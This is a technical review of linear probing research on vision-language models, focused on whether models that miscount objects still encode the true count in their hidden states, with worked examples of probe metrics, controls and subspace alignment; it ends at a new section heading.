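# Linear probes of internal and expressed information in multimodal models

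## Linear probes and how multimodal models turn images into answers

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity holds. The network stays unchanged. Researchers first used probes on image classifiers and then, for years, mostly on language models. More recently they have turned to multimodal models, which take in images, video or sound as well as text. Probes can often recover the right answer from these models' internal activity when their output is wrong.

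Suppose someone shows a model a picture of seven objects and asks how many there are, and the model answers "six". A probe trained on other pictures takes one vector from the middle of the same computation and outputs seven. The difference between what a probe recovers and what the model's answers convey is called the internal-expressed gap. It may be roughly right to say that the model "knew" there were seven, but the probe may have computed the count itself, or used something that correlates with number, such as how much of the picture is coloured in. Judging such a result requires knowing how the model gets from the picture to the word "six" and what a probe computes.

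### From pixels to a word

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images or video. Most openly available VLMs pass this visual input through a vision encoder, then a projector, then the language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examines all three stages.

The vision encoder splits the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the patches are 14 pixels wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The projector, usually a network of two or so layers, converts these vectors to the size that the language model takes. Qwen2.5-VL also merges every four neighbouring patches into one at this stage, which leaves 256 vectors, called visual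 tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the same architecture, the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding (the input vector) of any word.

The language model then works through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, including both visual tokens and question words. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Through attention, each position can draw on the positions before it, so information about the objects can move from the visual tokens to the question words and then to the last token. Kaduri and colleagues (2025), whose work Theodoridis and colleagues summarise, found that the last token attends mainly to text, which suggests that visual information reaches it indirectly, through the question words.

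At the last position, after the final layer and a normalisation step, comes the output layer. It is a plain linear map that gives every possible next token a score, or logit. If *h* is the final hidden state and *u* the output layer's vector for a given token, the score is the dot product *u* · *h*. Between "seven" and "six" only the difference of the two scores matters, the logit margin:

$$m = (u_{\text{seven}} - u_{\text{six}}) \cdot h$$

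In the example, *m* is negative, perhaps only slightly, and the model answers "six". The word alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

Some recent models also send visual features to the language model by routes other than the main projector. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder, passes them through separate projectors and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This technique is called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three of its several versions and finds that only the original brings in additional tokens or finer resolution at the later entry points. A low probe score on the main projector's output therefore does not show that the information failed to reach the language model, because it may have arrived by another route.

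A probe takes one vector as input, so researchers have to choose where in the model to take it from. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, use the last text token at every language-model layer, where the model is about to answer. Theodoridis and colleagues concatenate that vector with the average of all the visual tokens. Inside the vision encoder, where there is no question yet, researchers usually average over patches. But averaging discards the picture's layout, so a probe on the averaged vector may fail to tell left from right even when the separate patches would make the difference clear. For spatial questions, Theodoridis and colleagues therefore average the left and right parts of the picture separately and concatenate the two vectors.

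The meaning of a failed probe also depends on the layer. After the final normalisation, only a linear map remains before the scores, so Theodoridis and colleagues reason that anything not linearly encoded by then cannot influence the output. A failed probe there is stronger evidence that the information does not affect the output than a failed probe in an early layer, since later layers may still encode the information linearly.

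### What a probe computes

For counts from one to nine, a multinomial logistic probe has a weight vector *w* and a bias *b* for each count, and turns a hidden state *h* into nine probabilities:

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} \exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}$$

The probe predicts the count with the highest probability. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method this form. The probe closely resembles the output layer, since both map a vector linearly to a set of scores. But the output layer has to serve the whole vocabulary and every task the model performs, while the probe is trained only to predict the count, using examples labelled with it.

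Training adjusts only the *w*'s and *b*'s to raise the probability of the right label on the training pictures. The VLM's weights stay frozen, so training the probe cannot add information to the hidden states. Alain and Bengio point out that the optimisation problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Linear probes can still overfit. The language model inside Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM that both studies probe, has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a nine-way probe has 18,441 parameters. El-Shangiti and colleagues train on 936 pictures per synthetic dataset (80% of 1,170). With fewer pictures than dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show whether a property is linearly decodable. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on a test set that the probe has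 never seen.

Splitting the data into training and test sets takes some care. Theodoridis and colleagues, who work with simulated streets, train on some town maps and for most tasks test on a different one, so that a probe cannot score well by recognising a street. Researchers also tend to try every layer and report the best. If they choose that layer by its test score, luck inflates the result slightly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoid this by using only training data to choose the layer, separately for each held-out group.

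The studies report their results in several measures, and a good value in one can be a poor value in another.

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. An accuracy of 60% is weak for two equally common classes, where chance is 50%, but respectable for five, where chance is 20%. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy to (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns 60% into 20% for two classes and 50% for five.

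*F1* is useful when one label is rare. Suppose a model miscounts 20 pictures in 100, and a probe flags 25 as errors, 15 of them correctly. The probe's precision is 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. A probe that flags nothing would have 80% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no cut-off, which is a strength, but it can mislead when a probe is compared with a model's answers, because the model must choose a word while the probe gets credit for ranking alone.

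*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted and true numbers. When the true count is seven, it penalizes a probe that outputs two more than one that outputs six. Guesses near the middle of the range also score fairly well. If counts are evenly distributed from one to nine, a probe that always outputs five is off by only 2.2 on average.

### Three labels for one hidden state

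Researchers can train a probe to predict something other than the right answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues train three kinds of probe on the same hidden states, a design they adopt from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's (2025) work on arithmetic in text models. A true-count probe predicts the number of objects in the picture, *y*. A stated-count probe predicts the number the model will give, *ŷ*. An error probe predicts whether the two differ.

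| True count | Stated count | Error status | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| decodable | decodable | decodable | The state holds both the right count and the coming answer. This is the best case for an internal-expressed gap, if the true-count probe also works on pictures that the model gets wrong. |
| decodable | decodable | not decodable | Errors may be too rare to learn from, or the disagreement between the two counts may not be a linear function of the state. |
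| decodable | not decodable | either | The right count is there before the answer has taken shape, or the answer takes shape at another position. |
| not decodable | decodable | not decodable | The model probably answers from a wrong or coarse count. |
| not decodable | either | decodable | The error probe may rely on a sign of difficulty, such as a crowded scene. |
| not decodable | not decodable | not decodable | The information is gone, sits at other positions, or has a form that a linear probe misses. |

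The condition in the first row matters most. If a model counts correctly on 90 pictures out of 100, the true and stated counts are the same on those 90, so a probe that recovers only the model's own answer scores 90% on the true count. High accuracy over all the pictures is therefore weak evidence of a gap between the model's internal and expressed information. The two labels differ only on the ten failures, and a good model leaves few of them to test on.

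A linear probe cannot always tell whether the true and stated counts match, even when both are available to it, so the second row is not contradictory. When there are only two possible answers, whether the true and stated answers differ is their exclusive-or, which no single linear boundary can capture. Comparing the outputs of two separate count probes avoids this problem.

Theodoridis and colleagues call a model's wrong answer a *perceptual failure* if the needed visual information is not linearly decodable, and a *cognitive failure* if it is. The second term implies more than the measurement shows, because it would also cover a model whose scores rank the answers properly but are biased towards one word. A property can also be decodable without the model using it.

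### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels, so that each picture gets the count of some other picture, and training again is a simple check on how much of a probe's success comes from the model and how much from the probe. If the new probe still beats guessing on the test set, the experiment has a flaw, such as near-identical pictures in both the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this check for small networks trained on formal sequence tasks. Across ten shuffles, the average accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline in each of three tasks. Probes trained on the correct labels came close to 100%, except for one combination of task and network at 94%.

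Test accuracy on shuffled labels doesn't show how much a probe can memorise. Random labels for individual pictures don't carry over to new pictures, so even a probe with an enormous capacity for memorising will fail on the test set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a harder check for text. The real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tag 12. Because the same words recur in the test sentences, a probe can do well on the control task, but only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

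A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe did about as well on the real task, but it could have learned nearly everything by rote. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are a large part of the case for linear probes, although 71.2% on random tags suggests that linear probes can memorize a good deal too.

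The control also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. The first had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to extract from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind selectivity. It tests a method that poses the probing question to a language model as a prompt. The method reaches 74.5% accuracy on a control task with random labels, which would make it unselective, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper argues that the model contributes to the control score even when labels are random, because the task requires word identity and the hidden states supply it. The score therefore never measures the probe's contribution alone. That seems right, and it makes selectivity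 more useful for comparing probes than for calculating exactly how much a probe contributed.

Applying the idea beyond words requires another recurring element to replace the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success, and states from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, so that only position remains informative. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average in the two models. For pictures, the recurring element could be a background or a drawing template.

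Neither kind of control accounts for properties that correlate with the label. If pictures with more objects also contain more coloured area, a probe that measures area will do well on the true counts and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective even though it hasn't found a count.

### How the claim arose in text models

Alain and Bengio began with image classifiers, using probes to measure how well each layer separated the classes the network was learning to recognize. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they list.

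Linear probes can become more accurate in deeper layers even though no layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Probes measure how accessible information is, and accessibility can grow while information shrinks. "Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" illustrates this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. In the same paper, the layers of a completely untrained network cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe does not show that the model *learned* to represent anything.

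Between 2016 and 2019 researchers applied probes to language models and catalogued what they found there, from syntactic categories to sentence length, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. The step from "the state contains it" to "the model knows it but gives another answer" came into focus with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model knows "distinct from what they say", without right answers to train on. Their method completes each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looks for a linear direction in the hidden states that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. It minimises

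$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning one half to everything. Averaged over ten datasets and five of the six models tested, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the prompts were full of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

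Two reservations remain. First, the models reached 67.2% only after Burns and colleagues shifted the decision threshold so that "yes" and "no" came out equally often. They scored 62.8% without the shift, so moving the threshold closed about half of the gap to the probe without any access to hidden states. Second, the direction may not represent truth, since other features can also be consistent under negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the criticism that the method may pick up some other prominent feature of the text.

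In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define *hidden knowledge* by comparing how well different scoring methods rank answers. For each factual question, they collect right and wrong candidate answers and compute the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which a method scores the right answer higher, a quantity closely related to AUC. A model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its hidden states does better than every score that uses only its output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. A linear probe beat the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

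The test is necessarily looser than the definition. Where the definition says "every score", the test uses three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true. The probe was also trained on around 2,000 questions, while the three scores used no training questions. Villuri and colleagues pursue this point with a logic task in which most of what a probe recovers is already present in the output layer's scores.

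Synthetic images give researchers more control than factual questions, where nobody can be sure what a model absorbed in training. If a synthetic image shows seven objects, the correct count is in the input, the label is exact, and researchers can vary number, colour and size one at a time. Images also add places where information can be lost, because the count may disappear in the vision encoder or the projector before it reaches the language model.

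## Counting up to nine objects in an image

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether VLMs that miscount a few coloured shapes still hold the right count in their hidden states. They took most of their method from a study of addition in a text model. The image study covers more models and data, but the addition study deals better with the basic difficulty that the true and stated answers differ only when the model is wrong.

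### Addition in a text model

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave sums such as 327 + 471 to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result. Gemma writes numbers digit by digit, so the probes only had to predict the first digit, the hundreds. The model got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those, so little is lost by ignoring the other digits.

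The model gets only 1% of sums wrong, so a random sample of 800 would include about eight errors. Sun and colleagues therefore picked 800 sums so that the model was right on about half of them and gave each hundreds digit from two to nine about equally often. They trained the probes on 70% of these sums and tested them on the rest. A probe that recovers only the answer the model is about to give would get the true digit right about 50% of the time. In the last few layers, their better probes passed 90% accuracy on both the true digit and the one the model stated. With half the answers wrong, 90% accuracy on the true digit means at least 80% on the sums the model got wrong, even if the probe made no mistakes on the others.

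The probe might still have done the addition itself. To check, the same study trained probes on layer 5 of 26 to recover the digits of the two numbers being added. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%, yet probes for the sum did badly at that layer. A probe able to add would have succeeded there too. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. That seems right, since the control makes it unlikely that a probe adds from scratch, but a probe in a later layer could still finish a partly computed sum.

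Sun and colleagues also applied probes trained on bare sums to free-form reasoning about word problems. Multiclass logistic probes still recovered the stated digit in 87% of cases, but the true digit in only 64%.

### One number or nine scores

Sun and colleagues compared four types of probe, and El-Shangiti and colleagues follow them. Three have short formulas:

$$\hat y_{\text{regression}} = w \cdot h + b \qquad \hat y_{\text{logistic}} = \arg\max_i \,(w_i \cdot h) \qquad \hat y_{\text{circular}} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h)$$

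The regression outputs a single number, which the researchers round to the nearest integer. The logistic probe is the multinomial probe already described, with one weight vector per digit. The circular probe projects the state onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit. The fourth type, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has a hidden layer of 512 units between the state and the scores, so it can learn nonlinear functions.

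On the sums, the regression did poorly at every layer, while the other three reached about 92% for the stated digit. The regression and the logistic probe are both linear in the hidden state, so linearity can't explain the difference between them.

A regression works only if the states for one, two, three and so on lie in order along some direction, roughly evenly spaced. A logistic probe asks for much less: each number needs some direction in which it outscores the others. Suppose a model places the counts from one to nine on a circle, 40 degrees apart. A logistic probe can use each count's own position as its weight vector. The right count then scores 1, its neighbours score cos 40° ≈ 0.77, and the probe is never wrong. The regression has to flatten the circle onto a line, and the best it can do, by squared error, is this:

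| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression output, rounded | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

It gets three out of nine right, even though the state determines the count exactly. Gemma's hidden states show a similar layout. Sun and colleagues plotted the leading principal components and found that the hundreds digits formed no clear groups at layer 15 but formed a visible circle at layer 25.

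But regressions don't always fail on numbers. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven text models to count the words in bracketed lists of three to 15 words. A ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, predicted the true length from the last layer, after rounding, in 92% to 98% of cases. List lengths may be laid out differently from the digits of a sum, since a space of thousands of dimensions can hold both a roughly straight arrangement of numbers and a circular one. The poor regression result therefore describes Gemma's digits under one training recipe, and a study that tried only a regression could easily miss a linearly decodable count.

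This report classes logistic probes as linear, but the literature does not always do so. Sun and colleagues use "linear probe" only for the regression. El-Shangiti and colleagues say that "nonlinear probes" detect counting errors, although one of their detectors consists of two logistic probes.

### Four models and five sets of pictures

El-Shangiti and colleagues probed four models. InternVL2-1B and InternVL2-4B belong to an openly available family of VLMs, and Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B are from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's approximate number of parameters in billions.

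The researchers used a program to draw pictures of one to nine circles, squares or triangles in ten possible colours, each on a canvas of 512 by 512 pixels. The objects in a picture have either the same colour or varied colours, and either the same shape or varied shapes, which gives four sets. Each set has 1,170 pictures, or 130 for each count if the counts are equally common. A fifth set, CountBench, has real images. The researchers asked each model how many objects there were and told it to output only the count. They trained the true-count and stated-count probes on the last text token at every language-model layer, with three random seeds.

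On the synthetic sets, InternVL2-1B answers correctly in only 24% to 30% of cases, InternVL2-4B in 35% to 43%, Qwen3-VL-2B in 61% to 72%, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 67% to 92%. Most of the models are least accurate on images with one colour and mixed shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 91% and 92% on the two sets with uniform shapes, and mixing the shapes lowers its accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

### When each count becomes decodable

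Probes for the true count reach a high F1 in early layers and then level off, while probes for the stated count improve more slowly and peak near the output. El-Shangiti and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the information the model extracts from the image and the answer it outputs. The exception is InternVL2-1B, whose stated-count probes stay weak.

A late peak for the stated count would appear even in a model with no such gap. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of counting in video, points out that a linear probe on the last hidden state has no more capacity than the output layer. Conversely, if the next token is the count, the output layer's rows for the nine digits form a perfect probe for the stated count at that state. The stated count therefore has to be linearly decodable in the last hidden state. It is more informative to measure how early it becomes decodable and how that compares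 with the true count.

The same argument makes InternVL2-1B's weak stated-count probes puzzling. The state that produces the answer must contain the information that determines it, so the probes must have failed for some other reason. The model may rarely give certain counts, which would leave the probes few examples of them and lower an F1 averaged over the nine classes. Or the probed position may be slightly too early. The instructions ask for the count in angle brackets, so if the model starts its answer with a bracket, the state at the last text token has to determine only the bracket, and the digit can be determined one token later. Either explanation would make the weak result an artefact of the experiment.

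El-Shangiti and colleagues also probed the vision encoder and describe the same order there: MLP probes for the true count often peak by the fifth or tenth layer, while stated-count probes typically peak only in the last layers. The encoder never receives the question and gives no answer, so this late peak is unlikely to mark the point where the model settles on one. Because the question is always the same, the image largely determines what the model will say, including its mistakes. A stated-count probe can therefore succeed wherever the states contain the image features that cause those mistakes. The probes may peak late because deeper encoder layers make those features easier to extract.

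In the encoder, probes on the average of the patch vectors did better than probes on the last visual token. The researchers suggest that the information needed for counting is spread over the whole picture. That is plausible, but averaging also does part of the counting. If the patches of each object add about the same amount in some direction, the average rises in proportion to the number of objects, and the probe only has to read off the total. The probe would do equally well by reading total coloured area, unless the pictures hold that constant. This study has no equivalent of the layer 5 test in the addition study, which showed that a probe with access to the inputs could not compute the result.

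### Comparing the weights of two probes

If the model holds the true count but bases its answer on something else, the two kinds of probe should rely on different directions in the hidden state. El-Shangiti and colleagues compare those directions using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) devised in *SVCCA* to compare the representations that different layers or networks compute. El-Shangiti and colleagues apply it to the probes' weights in four steps.

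1. Stack the nine weight vectors of the true-count probe into a matrix with nine rows, and do the same for the stated-count probe.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find, for each matrix, the *k* perpendicular directions of unit length that account for most of its weights. They span the subspace from which the probe mainly reads. Call the two sets of directions *U*(true) and *U*(stated).
3. Multiply the two sets together and take the singular values ρ₁ to ρₖ of the product. The first is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the cosine for the best match perpendicular to that pair, and so on.
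4. Average the cosines:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \sigma_i\!\left(U_{\text{true}}^{\top}\, U_{\text{stated}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the subspaces coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular.

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the only possible counts are six and seven. The true-count probe has weights (2, 0) for "seven" and (−2, 0) for "six", so it uses only the first number and its direction is (1, 0). The stated-count probe has weights (1.8, 2.4) and (−1.8, −2.4), so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). With *k* = 1, the only cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. If a picture's hidden state is (1, −2), the true-count probe scores "seven" at 2 and "six" at −2, so it predicts seven. The stated-count probe scores "seven" at 1.8 − 4.8 = −3 and "six" at 3, so it predicts six from the same state.

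El-Shangiti and colleagues report that probes for the true count and probes for the model's stated count share part of their activation subspace but read it along misaligned directions. They take this as a sign that the model represents the true count and its answer differently. On CountBench, the two directions were nearly perpendicular for MLP and circular probes. They were much more closely aligned for the probes the paper labels linear, which matters for claims about what is linearly decodable. Alignment was lower when the best layers for the true-count and stated-count probes were further apart, but it was often low even when those layers were close together, so the distance between layers doesn't fully explain the misalignment.

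Low alignment is weaker evidence of separate information than it may seem, because a probe's weights alone don't determine what it measures. In the earlier example of a state with two numbers, suppose that both numbers equal the object count in every picture. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights, so their alignment is zero, yet they agree on every picture. Probes with high alignment can also disagree. If we swap the labels of the true-count probe above, so that (2, 0) now stands for "six", the new probe spans the same direction as the old one and their alignment is 1, but it gives the opposite answer every time. This can happen because the measure compares subspaces and ignores which count each direction stands for.

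A classifier's weights serve partly to cancel noise, so they may not point along the difference between the classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives this as a reason to build its directions from the average states of each class rather than from probe weights.

### How similar are two probes for the same thing?

Low alignment would mean more if probes trained on the same target were reliably similar, but experiments with text and driving scenes suggest that they often aren't. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* refitted one probe on different folds of its data, and the least similar pair of weights had a median cosine of only 0.82 to 0.84. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their questions. Theodoridis and colleagues compared probes for the same visual concept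 across different sets of traffic pictures. For most concepts, the matching pairs were more similar than other pairs, but the two probes for orientation had a cosine of at most 0.20. Those two probes were trained on different pictures, so this isn't a strict baseline, but it shows how low the cosine can be between probes for the same concept.

The counting data make instability likely. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the 936 training pictures of a synthetic set can span at most 936 of the 2,048 dimensions, so there are at least 1,112 directions in which a probe's weights don't affect its output on any training picture. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights in those directions towards zero, but without one they may largely keep their random starting values. Two true-count probes trained from different starting points could then look unrelated while giving the same answers. Two random nine-dimensional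 subspaces in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about √(9/2,048) ≈ 0.07, so two unrelated probes would also be "nearly perpendicular".

A suitable baseline would split the training pictures in half and train a true-count probe and a stated-count probe on each half. If the two true-count probes had an alignment of 0.5, but a true-count probe and a stated-count probe had an alignment of only 0.1, the low value would be evidence of a difference between the two kinds of probe. If both comparisons gave 0.1, it would show only that the probe weights are unstable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) runs a similar check on a text model. It fits part-of-speech probes separately on two halves of the data, with three seeds and a set of control probes, and verifies that its conclusions hold when the subspace is estimated on one half and accuracy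 is measured on the other. El-Shangiti and colleagues compare true-count probes only with stated-count probes, so their alignment scores lack this baseline.

Another option is to compare the count directions with the output layer itself, without a stated-count probe. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, did this for counting in text models and found cosines of at most 0.032 between the directions that encode counts and the output layer's rows for digits. This avoids the instability of the stated-count probe, but the probe that finds the count directions can still be unstable. The random level is also low again. Garcia retrained 36,864 parameters in those rows, which would fit nine rows of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

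The retraining result is more informative. Changing only the digit rows raised accuracy at choosing the next digit to between 61% and 100% on four tasks, so the last hidden states did contain usable counts that the old rows did not decode. But fitting new digit rows to labelled counts is much like training a logistic probe on the last layer, and the model still got none of the answers right when it was free to generate any text.

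### Scoring the wrong answers alone

The number of wrong answers limits what any of these probes can show. Each synthetic test set has 234 pictures. The accuracies that El-Shangiti and colleagues report imply the following numbers of wrong answers, averaged over seeds and rounded:

| Test set | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours, mixed shapes | 172 | 153 | 67 | 48 |
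| Mixed colours, one shape | 164 | 141 | 66 | 18 |
| One colour, mixed shapes | 177 | 133 | 90 | 77 |
| One colour, one shape | 179 | 141 | 71 | 22 |

Qwen3-VL-8B is right on 92.3% of the pictures with mixed colours and one shape, which leaves 18 errors. If *a* is the probe's accuracy and *m* the model's, the probe must be right on at least this share of the model's errors:

$$\frac{a - m}{1 - m}$$

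For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe accuracy of 95% guarantees an accuracy of only 35% on the model's errors. For InternVL2-1B on mixed colours and shapes, where *m* is 26.5%, a probe accuracy of 80% would guarantee 73%. Overall scores are therefore informative mainly for the weak models, and the weakest is the only one whose stated-count probes don't work well. F1 behaves much like accuracy here, as long as the nine counts are about equally common.

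Testing directly on 18 pictures would be better, but the result would be imprecise. If the probe got 14 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91%. Pooling the three seeds would help to the extent that they use different test pictures. Choosing pictures so that half the answers are wrong, as Sun and colleagues did with sums, would help more, and a program that draws shapes can generate as many pictures as needed. The F1 curves of El-Shangiti and colleagues combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how well the true-count probes do when the answer is wrong. Their error detectors, which they use to decide when to ask a model again, provide only indirect evidence on this.

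Ait Hou and colleagues report the missing figures for their word lists. Their probes were right on 85% to 96% of the lists that a model had miscounted, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels got about 7%, and always guessing the most common true length among the errors would have given 11% to 26%. The last comparison matters because errors cluster at certain lengths, so a probe could do fairly well by guessing those lengths. Qwen 2.5-32B, for example, got every ten-word list of common words right but only 5% of the eleven-word lists, often answering "12".

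On the same errors, a regression trained on the stated count recovered that count in only 40% to 76% of cases, so the probes for the true length weren't just recovering the model's answer. The low figures don't show that the stated answer is missing from the last layer, since the output layer computes the answer from it. The regression's single rounded number is a poor match for answers that jump to nearby even numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between the two probes is smaller for OLMo and Llama than for Qwen.

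They warn against measuring unexpressed information by the share of all cases in which the probe is right and the model wrong, because that share mostly reflects how often the model fails. It was 66.5% for OLMo 2-32B and 9.8% for Qwen 2.5-72B, but OLMo was wrong on 70% of the lists and Qwen on 11%. When only the models' errors are counted, the probes were right 95% of the time for OLMo and 86% for Qwen, a much smaller difference.

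For images, the closest equivalent uses pictures edited to contradict what a model learned in training. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only six of the edited ones. The true and stated counts therefore differ in nearly every edited picture, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B's 18 errors provide few such cases.

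Zhou and colleagues trained a nine-class MLP probe for each layer on the state at the final prompt token, and used only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out data. When a model wrongly answered with the familiar count, the probe assigned the true count more than half of the probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count. This supports the pattern that El-Shangiti and colleagues describe, though with nonlinear probes and for about half of the errors. The percentages may also be somewhat high, because a picture is included if the probe
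passes the threshold at just one of many layers.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a link between the internal count and the answer without comparing any weights. For each pair, they measured how far the edit moved the probe's scores from the familiar count towards the true one, and how far it moved the model's own output scores. In the 3B model, a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's scores went with a shift of 0.12 in the output scores for layers 12 to 23, and 0.88 for layers 24 to 35. The strong link in the last layers is expected, because those layers produce the output. The weak link in the middle layers is more interesting, because the count is often decodable there, yet a larger change in the decoded count hardly predicts a larger change in the answer. This result is closer than a low alignment score to what El-Shangiti and colleagues want to claim. El-Shangiti and colleagues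 also support their claim with a steering experiment on one model.

### Choosing the best layer

A probe's score also depends on how researchers pick its layer. Suppose a model has 28 layers and a probe on any of them would be right 80% of the time in the long run. On a test set of 234 pictures, the measured accuracies would vary by chance, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the layers were independent, the best of the 28 would score about 85%. On 18 pictures, the best would most likely get 17 or 18 right. Real layers are far from independent, since each one only updates the state it receives, so picking the best layer inflates the score by less than this. The inflation grows as the test set shrinks, so it is worst for the comparison on wrong answers alone.

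El-Shangiti and colleagues choose the layer for their error detector by its F1 on what they call a held-out validation set. But their training set of 936 pictures and test set of 234 already account for all 1,170 pictures. Unless they took the validation pictures from the training set, they chose the layer and scored it on the same pictures. Ait Hou and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by using the last layer for every model.

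The plots of F1 by layer don't suffer from this inflation, because they show every layer. The alignment analysis is more susceptible, because it measures the distance between the best layers for the true and stated counts. If the true-count curve is nearly flat from an early layer onwards, small random differences decide which layer scores best. The distance is then partly noise, and a large distance need not mean that the two counts become decodable at different depths.

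## Predicting from hidden states that a count is wrong

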